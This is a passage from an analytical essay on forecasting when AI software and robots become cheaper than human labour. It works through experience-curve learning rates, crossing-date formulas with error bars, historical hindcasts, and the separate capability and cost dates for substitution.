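Training costs matter for future prices because providers have little time to earn them back. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals. If prices only cover the cost of running a model, investors have to pay for the next one. If they stopped, existing models might stay cheap, but new and more efficient models would arrive less often, and new models have driven the fall in the fixed-capability price so far.

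### Restating the fall as a learning rate

All the rates so far are time trends. Turning one into a learning rate requires the growth of cumulative production, which for inference could be the number of tokens that all models have ever processed:

learning rate = 1 − (price after a year ÷ price before)^(1 ÷ doublings per year)

If cumulative tokens grow tenfold in a year, they double 3.3 times. If the price falls tenfold over the same year, it halves with each doubling, which is a learning rate of 50%. If tokens grow only fourfold, they double twice, and the same fall in price means a learning rate of 68%.

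The best public token counts come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Zhang and colleagues report that its volume grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. That is growth of about 36-fold a year, or just over five doublings. When volume grows this fast and steadily, cumulative volume grows at nearly the same rate. The table combines three growth rates with four estimates of the fall in price.

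| Yearly fall in price | Tokens grow 4-fold a year | Tokens grow 10-fold | Tokens grow 36-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| 70% (Zhang and colleagues) | 45% | 30% | 21% |
| 80%, or fivefold | 55% | 38% | 27% |
| 90%, or tenfold | 68% | 50% | 36% |

The 21% rate is the only one in the table whose price and volume data come from the same study. Its match with the rates for memory chips and batteries is probably a coincidence. OpenRouter may have grown partly by taking customers from other sellers, and its data leave out chatbots and large companies with their own contracts. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenRouter's volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing, which suggests that the 36-fold figure is not wildly wrong. But calculating a worldwide learning rate would require token counts from every large provider, including OpenAI and Anthropic,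 over several years.

An experience curve for AI inference also needs a better unit than the token. A token counts the same whether it comes from a small model or a large reasoning model, and even if it is cached and costs almost nothing to process. Measuring computing power instead greatly changes the result. If cumulative computing grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for sales of AI chips, a tenfold annual fall in price would imply a learning rate of 82%.

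It is doubtful that greater use is what makes software such as AI cheaper. Even if it is, a learning rate somewhere between 9% and 82% is too vague to forecast with. A forecaster is better off stating how much the price of inference falls per year, along with the benchmark and score it applies to.

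## Turning a learning rate into a date with error bars

To turn a learning rate into a date, a forecaster also needs the machine's cost today, the worker's wage, and how fast cumulative production and wages will grow. The calculation takes one line, but estimating its error is harder. For most machines, the date could be off by several years.

### The crossing-date formula

Suppose cumulative production grows steadily, so that its natural logarithm rises by g each year. If production doubles every two years, g is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35. On an experience curve, the log of the machine's cost then falls by |w| × g a year, where |w| is the size of the curve's exponent. If the log of the wage rises by h a year, the gap between machine and worker closes by |w| × g + h each year. The gap starts at ln(machine cost ÷ wage), so:

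years to crossing = ln(machine cost ÷ wage) ÷ (|w| × g + h)

The forecaster must compare the machine's and the human worker's costs per unit of finished work, and adjust both for inflation or neither. The machine must also be able to do the task, which for AI software is often harder to achieve than a lower cost.

Suppose a machine costs $50 per human-equivalent hour and a worker costs $30, cumulative production doubles every two years, and pay rises by 1% a year. The starting gap is ln(50 ÷ 30), or 0.51.

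| Learning rate | Size of w | Yearly fall in the machine's cost | Years to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 11% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 5% | 8.2 |

Production growth matters as much as the learning rate, because the formula multiplies the two. At a learning rate of 20%, the crossing comes after 2.2 years if production doubles every year and after 7.8 years if it doubles every four years. If production doubles every eight years, the recent pace for industrial robots, the crossing comes after 13.5 years.

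### Costs that do not fall

The formula applies the learning rate to the machine's whole cost, but part of that cost may not fall with experience. The robot, for instance, makes up only about a third of the cost of a working industrial system. If a third of the $50 follows the 20% curve and the rest stays fixed, the crossing moves from about 4 years to about 17.

Even that late date requires wages to rise. The fixed part of the cost is $33.33, so if wages stayed at $30, the machine would never become cheaper than the worker, however many machines the industry built. At that wage, the machine could become cheaper only if more than 40% of its cost followed the curve.

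Much of the floor in robotics is the labor of people such as installers and technicians, whose pay also rises. The table shows the years to crossing at a 20% learning rate under different assumptions about the floor and wages.

| Share of cost on the curve | Wages up 1% a year, rest fixed | Wages up 1% a year, rest rises with them | Wages flat, rest fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
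| Two-thirds | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Half | 10.0 | 13.2 | 14.4 |
| One-third | 17.5 | Never | Never |

A high floor also makes the date more sensitive to errors in the machine's estimated cost. A cost of $55 instead of $50 would delay the crossing by less than a year if the whole cost follows the curve. If only a third does, the delay would be about six years, because the two lines are nearly parallel where they meet.

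A cost floor can fall. If an employer finds that one technician can look after twenty robots instead of ten, the floor drops a great deal. But a forecast that includes this saving needs a separate argument and evidence for it, because a learning rate for robot hardware doesn't cover the technician's labor.

### A model of the error

Forecasters usually fit a straight line to past costs on a logarithmic scale and extend it. This treats each year's deviation as temporary, as if a cost that is 10% too high this year will be back on the line next year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

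log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

A shock in this model is permanent, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended. The forecast therefore starts from the latest price and continues at the average past rate. After t years, the variance of the error in the log of the cost is:

s² × (t + t² ÷ m)

Here s is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from new shocks accumulating. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which carries into every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back.

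The estimated trend depends only on the first and last prices in the record, since the ups and downs in between cancel out. This is why the learning rate for Germany's average robot price differed so much between records starting in 2009 and 2010.

For the machine in the example, suppose that s is 0.10 and m is 15. An s of 0.10 means that the cost typically ends the year about 10% above or below its trend. That is a fair guess. Farmer and Lafond found that costs are more volatile in technologies that improve faster, and their fitted line gives an s of about 0.10 for a cost that falls by 11% a year. In their data, s was 0.15 for solar modules and 0.38 for memory chips.

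After eight years, the forecast puts the log of the machine's cost 0.46 below the log of the wage. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.10 × √(8 + 64 ÷ 15), or 0.35. The gap is therefore 1.3 standard deviations, which gives a 91% chance that the machine is cheaper than the worker at that point. The same calculation gives a 4% chance after two years.

| Years from now | Chance that the machine is cheaper, independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
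|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 47% |
| 6 | 77% | 72% |
| 8 | 91% | 84% |
| 12 | 98% | 94% |

The last column allows for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. A shortage of parts that begins in autumn, for example, will probably still be raising prices in spring. Good and bad years cancel out less when shocks carry over than when they are independent. In the version that best matches past errors, each year is affected by its own shock plus 63% of the previous year's, which nearly doubles the variance over long periods.

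With independent shocks, the chance that the crossing has happened reaches 10% after 2.4 years and 90% after 7.9 years. Correlated shocks widen that range to 2.2–9.9 years. The central forecast is still 4.2 years, so the crossing could come about two years earlier than forecast or almost six years later. Published forecasts of machine labor rarely give a range.

These figures don't include uncertainty about the wage, and each gives the chance that the machine is cheaper in a particular year. The machine could become cheaper and then lose its advantage for a while if its price rises, as battery prices did in 2026.

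A shorter record makes the date less certain. Using five yearly changes instead of fifteen lowers the chance at year 8 with correlated shocks from 84% to 78%. For humanoid robots, there are hardly any comparable prices from which to estimate the trend or s.

An expected boom in production also widens the range. Lafond and colleagues derived the error for an experience curve, and with steady growth it is the same formula. But if production grows twice as fast in the future as it did in the data, the second term becomes about four times as large, because the forecaster is applying a slope measured over a few doublings to many more. If production of the machine in the example used to double only every four years, the chance of a crossing by year 8 falls from 91% to 82% with independent shocks.

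### How well the method did on past data

Researchers test these formulas with hindcasts, in which they give a formula only the data available at some past date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment, computer hardware, household appliances and foods. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they took six years of costs, forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated this, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

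The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts. But when the formula assumed independent shocks, it gave squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% carryover to close that gap, so we should expect the corrected formula to fit on average. It is more impressive that one number fits forecasts of every length from one year to twenty. Forecasts beyond about eleven years tended to be a little too optimistic, although few series were long enough to test this.

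Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with experience curves, using the same six-year windows and the 51 of 53 technologies that had usable production data. They based the experience-curve forecasts on actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, these forecasts of cost were only slightly more accurate than those from a time trend. When one method's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

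This agrees with the near tie that Nagy and colleagues found on 62 technologies. However, Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Alberth in which the experience curve did far better, though that study measured its forecasts in doublings of production rather than years.

The two methods give such similar results because steady growth in production turns an experience curve into a time trend. For solar modules, the experience curve implied a yearly change of −0.1209 in the log of the price, and the time trend gave −0.1213.

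Yearly swings in factory output do little to separate the two methods, because cumulative production adds up everything ever made and so smooths out the swings. Lafond and colleagues show that if output grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of output. A forecaster who expects past growth to continue therefore loses little by using a time trend instead of production data.

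The method has also passed one test on data that did not exist when the forecast was made. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price of solar modules, $0.82 per watt in 2013, would keep falling by about 10% a year, which implies about $0.45 in 2019. The actual 2019 price was $0.38, according to Our World in Data, well inside the forecast's margin of error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because solar was already a famous success by 2013.

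Even so, these forecasts leave a wide range of possible costs. With the example's numbers and correlated shocks, the actual cost after ten years has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 58% and 173% of the predicted cost.

### Whether production causes the fall

Anyone who argues that a surge of robot orders would bring the crossing date forward has to show that production causes costs to fall. Ordinary price data can hardly settle that question, because the two methods are nearly tied.

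The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that experience curves mix up two effects, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model. Costs fall partly with experience and partly by themselves, and demand grows partly by itself and partly because the product gets cheaper. The slope that an analyst measures is then:

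measured slope = −(a + b × d) ÷ (a × e + d)

Here a is the yearly fall in cost that doesn't depend on production, b is the true effect of experience, d is the growth in demand that doesn't depend on price, and e is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose experience has no effect on costs, so b is zero. Costs fall by 5% a year because of research done elsewhere, demand grows by 5% a year even at constant prices, and each 1% fall in price adds 1% to sales. Production then grows by 10% a year while costs fall by 5%, so the measured slope is −0.5, a learning rate of 29%. The data would form a clean straight line, but a government that paid for extra production because of it would get no reduction in cost.

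Some technologies also improve before commercial production begins. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly this way, through deliberate research into new materials, process changes and smaller features. Progress therefore doesn't require production, though production may still help once sales begin. Funk and Magee say that researchers still have to measure how much research and production each contribute.

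The best reply comes from the Second World War, when low prices did not drive the orders. Output also rose and then fell, which separates the effect of experience from the effect of time. Ford's production of one model of armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the labor needed per car kept falling.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three sets of American wartime data and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The table gives the coefficients on experience as learning rates.

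| Data | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate, allowing for a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of about 500 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 12% | 7% | 54% |

So experience caused only about half of the fall in costs. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also attributes the fall to the two causes in roughly similar proportions. Our World in Data goes further than the study in saying that cumulative experience drove the decline.

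The wartime evidence has weaknesses. The data on unit costs contain only two observations per product. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if the analysis includes a separate time trend for each branch of the military. There were no monthly figures for research spending, which grew fast during the war and could account for part of either effect. Mishina's study of the B-17 plant points the other way, since productivity there stopped rising when Boeing cut production. Still, the wartime evidence is better evidence of cause and effect than any peacetime price series, and an even split is a reasonable working assumption.

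Under that assumption, the next table shows how many years the machine in the example would take to reach the crossing if production growth changes from now on. The learning rate in the past data is 20%.

| Cause of past cost reductions | Production doubles every year | Every two years, as before | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 2.2 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Half experience, half time | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
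| Time only | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

All three rows give the same crossing date as long as growth stays the same. With the even split, a boom brings the crossing forward by a little over a year instead of two, and a slump delays it by much less than it would under a pure experience curve.

### Forecasting the production

Lafond and colleagues used the true future production in their forecasts, so their error formula leaves out errors in predicting production. Those errors are hard to avoid because production depends on the cost being forecast.

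In the worked case, cumulative production has to grow a little more than fourfold before the machine is as cheap as the worker. Customers must therefore buy more than three times as many machines as the industry has made so far, while the machine still costs more than the $30 worker. Some will have reason to, because they pay higher wages, run the machine around the clock, or can't hire anyone. A forecast should identify these early buyers and estimate how many machines they need, because if they buy too few, production won't grow enough to make the machine as cheap as the worker.

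The link between cost and sales also magnifies errors. In Nordhaus's model, suppose all cost reductions come from experience at a learning rate of 20%, and a 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%. Each percentage point of outside growth in demand then becomes 2.8 points of growth in production, because every sale lowers the price and brings in further sales. If the forecaster overestimates outside growth by 5 points, the crossing comes after 6.7 years instead of the predicted 4.2. The same compounding could have magnified errors in ARK's forecast for industrial robots.

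Sales may also respond unevenly to price cuts. A cut from $50 to $40 might win few customers from a worker who costs $30, while a cut from $31 to $29 might win many. A model that assumes one fixed response to price would tend to predict too much growth before the crossing and too little after it.

### Which production counts

Even with a perfect sales forecast, a forecaster must still decide which technologies' production lowers the cost of the one being forecast. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much this matters for electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial types are alkaline, which makes up nearly all of the roughly 24 gigawatts installed so far, and the newer proton exchange membrane (PEM) type, which accounts for about 1 gigawatt.

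Atouife and Jenkins estimate how much buyers would have to spend on PEM stacks, the core of the machine, to halve their cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. At the 20% learning rate they use throughout, this takes just over three doublings of capacity. If both types share one experience curve, the doublings start from 24 gigawatts, so buyers have to add almost 200 gigawatts and spend about $60 billion on stacks. If PEM has its own curve, the doublings start from 1 gigawatt, so they come sooner and buyers have to spend only about $3 billion.

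Forecasts of humanoid costs depend on the same choice, though forecasters usually don't mention it. Suppose manufacturers add a million humanoids to the roughly 20,000 that existed at the end of 2025. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost would fall by about 72% if humanoids have their own curve, but by only about 4% if they share one with the 7 to 8 million industrial robots ever made. The actual drop would probably be somewhere in between, because humanoids use motors and gears like those in other robots, but their hands and legs are new. Memory chips were also an in-between case, since firms learned about a third as much from a rival's chip as from their own.

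Using separate curves can make a forecast more pessimistic. If trade barriers stop Chinese and Western manufacturers from learning from each other, each side needs its own doublings of cumulative production to cut costs. The side that builds fewer machines falls behind, and reaching the same low cost everywhere takes more total production.

Learning about installation may be even more local, because installation depends on local labor, rules and contractors. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for everything in an American electrolyzer plant except the stack. Under their deployment projection for 2030, the cost is about $215 per kilowatt higher if Americans learn only from American projects than if they learn from everyone's. In China the difference is negligible, because these costs are already low there. Robots also need local installers, so a country with few of them could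 have a later crossing date even if it pays the same price for the robot.

### Technologies without a price record

All the hindcasts use technologies with years of recorded prices, which researchers rarely collect for products that failed or stayed expensive. Lafond and colleagues took their examples mostly from published experience curves, and they warn of a strong sample bias.

Farmer and Lafond then narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 technologies, including crude oil, cane sugar, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But the resulting error bars apply only to a technology already known to be getting cheaper, and nobody yet knows whether humanoids of constant quality are getting cheaper.

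A forecaster can roughly allow for this by assuming an 80% chance that the machine in the example is on its 20% curve and a 20% chance that its cost has no trend. The 80% reflects the 53 of 66 technologies that improved. With correlated shocks, the chance that the machine is cheaper than the worker after eight years then drops from 84% to about 70%. Even 80% is probably too high, because most products that never got cheaper were not among the 66.

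## Where the experience curve fails for software

Error bars on a crossing date are meaningful only if the machine's cost follows an experience curve. An experience curve suited Wright's airplanes fairly well because a factory built nearly the same airplane again and again. AI software differs from those airplanes in almost every respect, and robots are somewhere in between.

### Copies cost almost nothing

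A developer trains an AI model once and can then copy it almost for free, so getting better at copying it saves little. The average cost per use depends mainly on how many uses the developer can spread the development cost over.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates these costs for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, then about $4 billion on inference in the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. Development therefore added about $1.25 to every dollar spent on inference. The table shows how that amount would have changed if OpenAI had kept the model for longer and spent $1 billion a month on inference.

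| Months in use | Development cost per $1 of inference | Total cost | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.25 | $2.25 | |
| 8 | $0.63 | $1.63 | 28% |
| 16 | $0.31 | $1.31 | 19% |
| 32 | $0.16 | $1.16 | 12% |

An analyst with only the first three rows would find a learning rate of about 24%, close to the rates for memory chips and batteries, even though nobody had improved at anything. The saving shrinks with each doubling because the inference still costs a dollar, and it returns to its largest size when a new model arrives. Wright's curve also included some spreading of set-up time, but people in his factory were learning too.

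The $5 billion figure depends partly on which costs are counted. Sevilla and colleagues point out that it could also include OpenAI's work on earlier reasoning models, or failed experiments. Some of the same research will probably also help with GPT-6.

Average cost can even rise, which is impossible on an experience curve because cumulative production never falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic has to pay for its computing even if its customers leave. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, its commitments come to $895.4 billion, or about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If half of a provider's rented chips stood idle, the cost of each token would roughly double. Extra capacity can also be expensive. Rijo blames $5 billion of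 short-term computing for turning Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss.

### Progress follows research more than sales

An aircraft factory learns by making airplanes, but an AI developer does most of its learning before it sells anything. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes an engineer who plans the training of a language model as "using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft". The comparison is fair because a model's errors fall in a regular way as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. But that curve counts only the tokens the model reads in training, not those the developer later sells to customers.

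AI developers have increased their research quickly. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

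Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, so the computing needed for the same work falls by about 52%. This is like an experience curve with research instead of production on the horizontal axis. Cumulative research input is a better measure of experience than tokens sold, but the estimate is not yet precise. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 27% to 83%, and the data on research staff and on efficiency cover different periods.

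Use still helps. Developers can learn from users' corrections and complaints, although the effect is hard to separate from that of their other research. Sales also help fund research, but in OpenAI's case not enough. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI had about $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent about $8.8 billion on inference. The remaining $4.3 billion would have covered less than a third of the $15 billion it spent on research and development. Investors covered the rest, presumably because they expected much more use later.

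Robots probably learn more from use than chatbots do, because working robots gather data on physical tasks every day. *The industrial explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) notes that such data are expensive to gather, while office work leaves behind documents and meeting notes that can train an AI.

Novikov's model shows how this could produce a real experience curve. In its simplest version, a learner fails the first time it meets a situation and never again. Suppose a robot has to handle 1,000 kinds of parcel, all equally common. The chance that the next parcel is of a new kind falls to 37% after 1,000 parcels, 14% after 2,000 and 2% after 4,000. That is much faster than an experience curve, because each doubling removes a larger share of the remaining failures. But if a few kinds are common and many are rare, the chance can fall by about the same percentage with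 every doubling, which is Wright's pattern. Warehouses probably resemble the second case. Even then, the right measure of experience is the number of parcels handled. The number of robots built is only a rough substitute, and a poor one if many of them stand idle or appear only in demonstrations.

### New tasks and cheaper tasks

An experience curve also requires a product that stays roughly the same. The fixed-capability price meets this requirement by holding the benchmark score constant, but each new model does things that no earlier model could do at any price, so there are no past prices for those tasks from which to project a curve.

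Tadepalli separates progress in efficiency, which is how much useful output a unit of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Tadepalli's model concerns AI research, where most economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Employers face the same problem, because if a cheap agent can't prepare a correct tax return, a hundred copies of it probably can't either.

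Tadepalli treats higher quality and lower cost as interchangeable within a task, so a model that writes better code for the same money counts as a gain in efficiency. This is a simplification, since an employer who needs one good contract has no use for two mediocre ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how models have improved. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They gave models released between April 2025 and April 2026 several attempts at each task, with large token budgets, and treated a task as within reach if at least two attempts succeeded. The table sorts their results into Tadepalli's categories.

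| Measure | What it counts | Category | Benchmarks on which newer models improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of tasks within reach | Capability | 6 of 6 |
| Reliability | Share of attempts that succeed on those tasks | Efficiency | 5 of 6 |
| Token use | Output tokens needed to solve those tasks | Efficiency | 4 of 6 |

Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark, and on three of them the gains were significantly larger for harder tasks. They did not use significantly fewer tokens on FrontierMath or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, though the dollar cost may have fallen on both if the price per token dropped. Still, a forecaster who tracked only the cost of old tasks would have missed the most consistent improvement, which was in how many tasks the models could solve.

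### A capability date and a cost date

On an experience curve, a machine starts out expensive and gradually becomes cheaper, but AI can go from failing at a task to doing it cheaply in a single release. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of the AI-agent formula, in which the cost of a correct answer is infinite if the model never succeeds.

In the earlier example, a task costs $60 when an employee does it and $12 each time an agent attempts it, including the check. If we ignore undetected errors, the cost of an accepted result depends on the success rate as follows.

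| Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite |
| 1% | $1,200 |
| 5% | $240 |
| 20% | $60 |
| 50% | $24 |
| 90% | $13 |

A new model that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the cost per successful result by 98% on the day of its release, even if the price of a token stays the same. The drop is sudden partly because each result is graded as right or wrong. Novikov notes that such grading changes the shape of a learning curve, so the model's underlying skill may have improved more gradually. But employers often have to grade work this way too, because a result is either usable or not.

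These jumps don't show up in averages over many problems. Erol and colleagues calculated the lowest cost of getting a correct answer when both a model and a human expert are available. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average cost was $14.01 with GPT-4o and the expert, but $2.03 with o3-mini and the expert. For difficult quantitative problems in general, the cost roughly halved every few months. The average can fall smoothly like this even if the cost of each problem drops all at once, when a model first solves it and the expert is no longer needed.

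A forecast for a particular task therefore needs two dates:

earliest date of substitution = the later of the capability date and the cost date

The capability date is when a machine can first do the task to an acceptable standard, whatever the cost. The cost date is when the computing or robot time for the task becomes cheaper than the worker. Before the capability date, forecasters can only guess how much computing the task will need.

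Suppose that AI can now complete 10-hour tasks half the time, and that this time horizon doubles every 131 days, the rate Tadepalli takes from METR's data since 2023. Suppose also that the computing for a longer task would cost 25 times as much as the worker today, and that its price falls fivefold a year. The computing would then cost the same as the worker in two years. AI would reach a 40-hour time horizon sooner, after two doublings or about nine months, so the employer would have to wait for the price to fall. A 640-hour horizon would take six doublings, or about 2.2 years, so cheaper computing would not bring substitution forward for tasks of that length.

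Tadepalli uses the same trend to estimate how quickly AI becomes able to do more of the work in AI research. If the lengths of research tasks follow the pattern in METR's test set, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Other plausible assumptions about task lengths give estimates from 30% to 73%. The test set contains only 96 tasks, mostly in software, so these percentages don't apply to nursing or plumbing.

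The two dates are not fully independent, because a larger token budget can make a model more capable. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, nearly doubling the usual token limit added only 0.3 points. An employer can therefore bring the capability date forward for some tasks by paying for more tokens, but has to wait for a better model for others.

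Needing both conditions also lowers the odds. If a task has a 60% chance of reaching its capability date by 2030 and a 70% chance of reaching its cost date, the chance that it reaches both is 42% if the two are independent. The same thing happens in Tadepalli's model of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of simulations and capability in 85%, but both did in only 49%.

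### Updating the machines already installed

Better hardware usually reaches customers when they buy new machines. If robot owners replace a twelfth of their robots each year, a better motor takes six years to reach half the fleet. A software update can reach every compatible robot overnight, including those bought years ago.

An experience curve tracks the cost of new units, so it misses this saving. It also misleads about how substitution might spread. Better hardware makes robots cheaper than workers one purchase at a time, whereas better software could do so for many employers in the same week, without any new purchases. An employer who expects good updates might even buy a robot that still costs more than a worker.

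Updates can't fix everything, though. A robot's motors and hands limit how fast it can work, and its computer may be too slow to run the newest model. Much of the tuning may also be specific to one site, as when Robotera's engineers spent half a year adjusting six robots in a single parcel center. And a bad update can stop a whole fleet at once, which a worn-out motor rarely does.

### Robots are part hardware and part software

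In the formula for robot labor, only the hardware clearly follows an experience curve. The robot's speed and its share of acceptable results depend largely on software, which can improve without more production. The illustrative $35,000 robot works at half human speed and costs $6.75 an hour to run, of which hardware is $1.75. Doubling its speed at the same hourly cost would halve the cost of its work, while free hardware would cut that cost by only about a quarter. The table assumes a learning rate of 20%.

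| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $13.50 |
| Production doubles twice, only hardware gets cheaper | $12.24 |
| Production doubles twice, all hourly costs fall | $8.64 |
| Speed doubles, no extra production | $6.75 |

Doubling the robot's speed cuts costs more than two doublings of cumulative production would, even if we generously assume that technicians and electricity get cheaper at the same rate as the robot.

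If both changes happened over the same few years, the cost would fall to $6.12. An analyst who plotted that fall against production would find a learning rate of 33%, although production had lowered the cost by only about 5% per doubling. The analyst would then forecast costs that are far too low, because software can't repeat the speed gain as easily. Doubling a robot's speed from half that of a person only matches the person, but doubling it again requires the robot to work twice as fast as a person. A sensible forecast uses the experience curve for the hardware and a separate, explicit assumption for speed and reliability.

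The two parts probably improve at different rates. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that chips double in computing per dollar about every two years. For robot technology, it estimates a doubling time of one to four years. That range is wide because it rests on both Goldman Sachs's estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year and the bank's earlier forecast that they would fall by 15 to 20% a year.

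### Whether smarter producers learn faster

All measured learning rates come from factories that people designed and ran. Forethought's essay describes a scenario in which AI systems direct robots that build more robots, but it uses learning rates from existing industries. One reader objected that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should need fewer doublings of cumulative production to halve the cost, because it would learn more from each unit.

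One of the essay's authors replied that this would help only once. If a superintelligence learns ten times as much from each robot, the effect is the same as multiplying cumulative production by ten. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost would drop by 52% and then continue to fall by 20% per doubling.

The reader asked whether, by the same logic, a factory run by ten-year-olds would need ten times as many robots to reach the same cost. The author thought the children would more likely get stuck at a high cost, or never build a working robot. The reader inferred that the gap between good and bad learners can keep growing. For example, modern engineers can design a rope bridge that holds on the first try, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author liked the example and accepted that the one-time gain could be as large as 10,000-fold. If such a gain arrived gradually,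 it would look much like a steeper curve.

Novikov's model partly supports the author's argument. A learner that becomes more likely to master each new situation needs fewer trials, but the frequency of each situation still determines the slope. However, the model leaves out generalization, so a learner can't use one situation to prepare for another. The bridge engineers did prepare this way, so the model excludes the reader's best argument by assumption.

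The reader suspected that learning rates differ between car companies, but neither side had data. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese chip makers learned no faster than others. This is slight evidence that firms share a learning rate, but the skill gap between those firms was tiny compared with the one in the debate. For now the question hardly affects forecasts of robot costs, because people still run the factories. The essay assumes AI that is only as good as the best humans.

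### What the curve still gets right

AI also depends on chips and data centers, which can have experience curves like other manufactured goods. This hardware affects AI's capability as well as its cost. In Tadepalli's calibration, better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest. A forecaster can reasonably use an experience curve for the hardware part of the forecast.

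Inference at a fixed level of performance has also kept getting cheaper, even though software violates most of the curve's assumptions. A curve can forecast well without explaining the trend. Novikov shows that three different mechanisms produce learning curves of the same shape, so a forecaster can't infer the cause from the shape, but may not need to know it just to predict next year's price.

The cause of falling prices matters when conditions change. If investors cut research budgets while customers kept using more tokens, a curve based on tokens sold would still predict the usual fall in price. The price would probably fall more slowly, as a forecaster who tracked research spending would expect.

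## Whether cost curves or capability benchmarks time substitution better

Machines can replace a worker at a task only once they are able to do it and cost less than the worker, so the better forecasting method is the one that tracks whichever condition is met later. For most work done on a screen, that condition is capability, because an agent that can do the task usually costs far less than a person. Cost matters much more for physical work.

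### From test results to a date

METR's time horizon is the best-known basis for capability forecasts. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and all of them involved software engineering or research, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR times human experts on the tasks, then runs each model about eight times on each one, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to the successes and failures:

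chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

Task length is the time a human needs to complete the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 50% for any k. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

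METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR (2026), growth then sped up, and the horizon increased about sixfold in the nine months after that paper. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

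The forecast itself takes one line:

months to target = doubling time × log2(target length ÷ current horizon)

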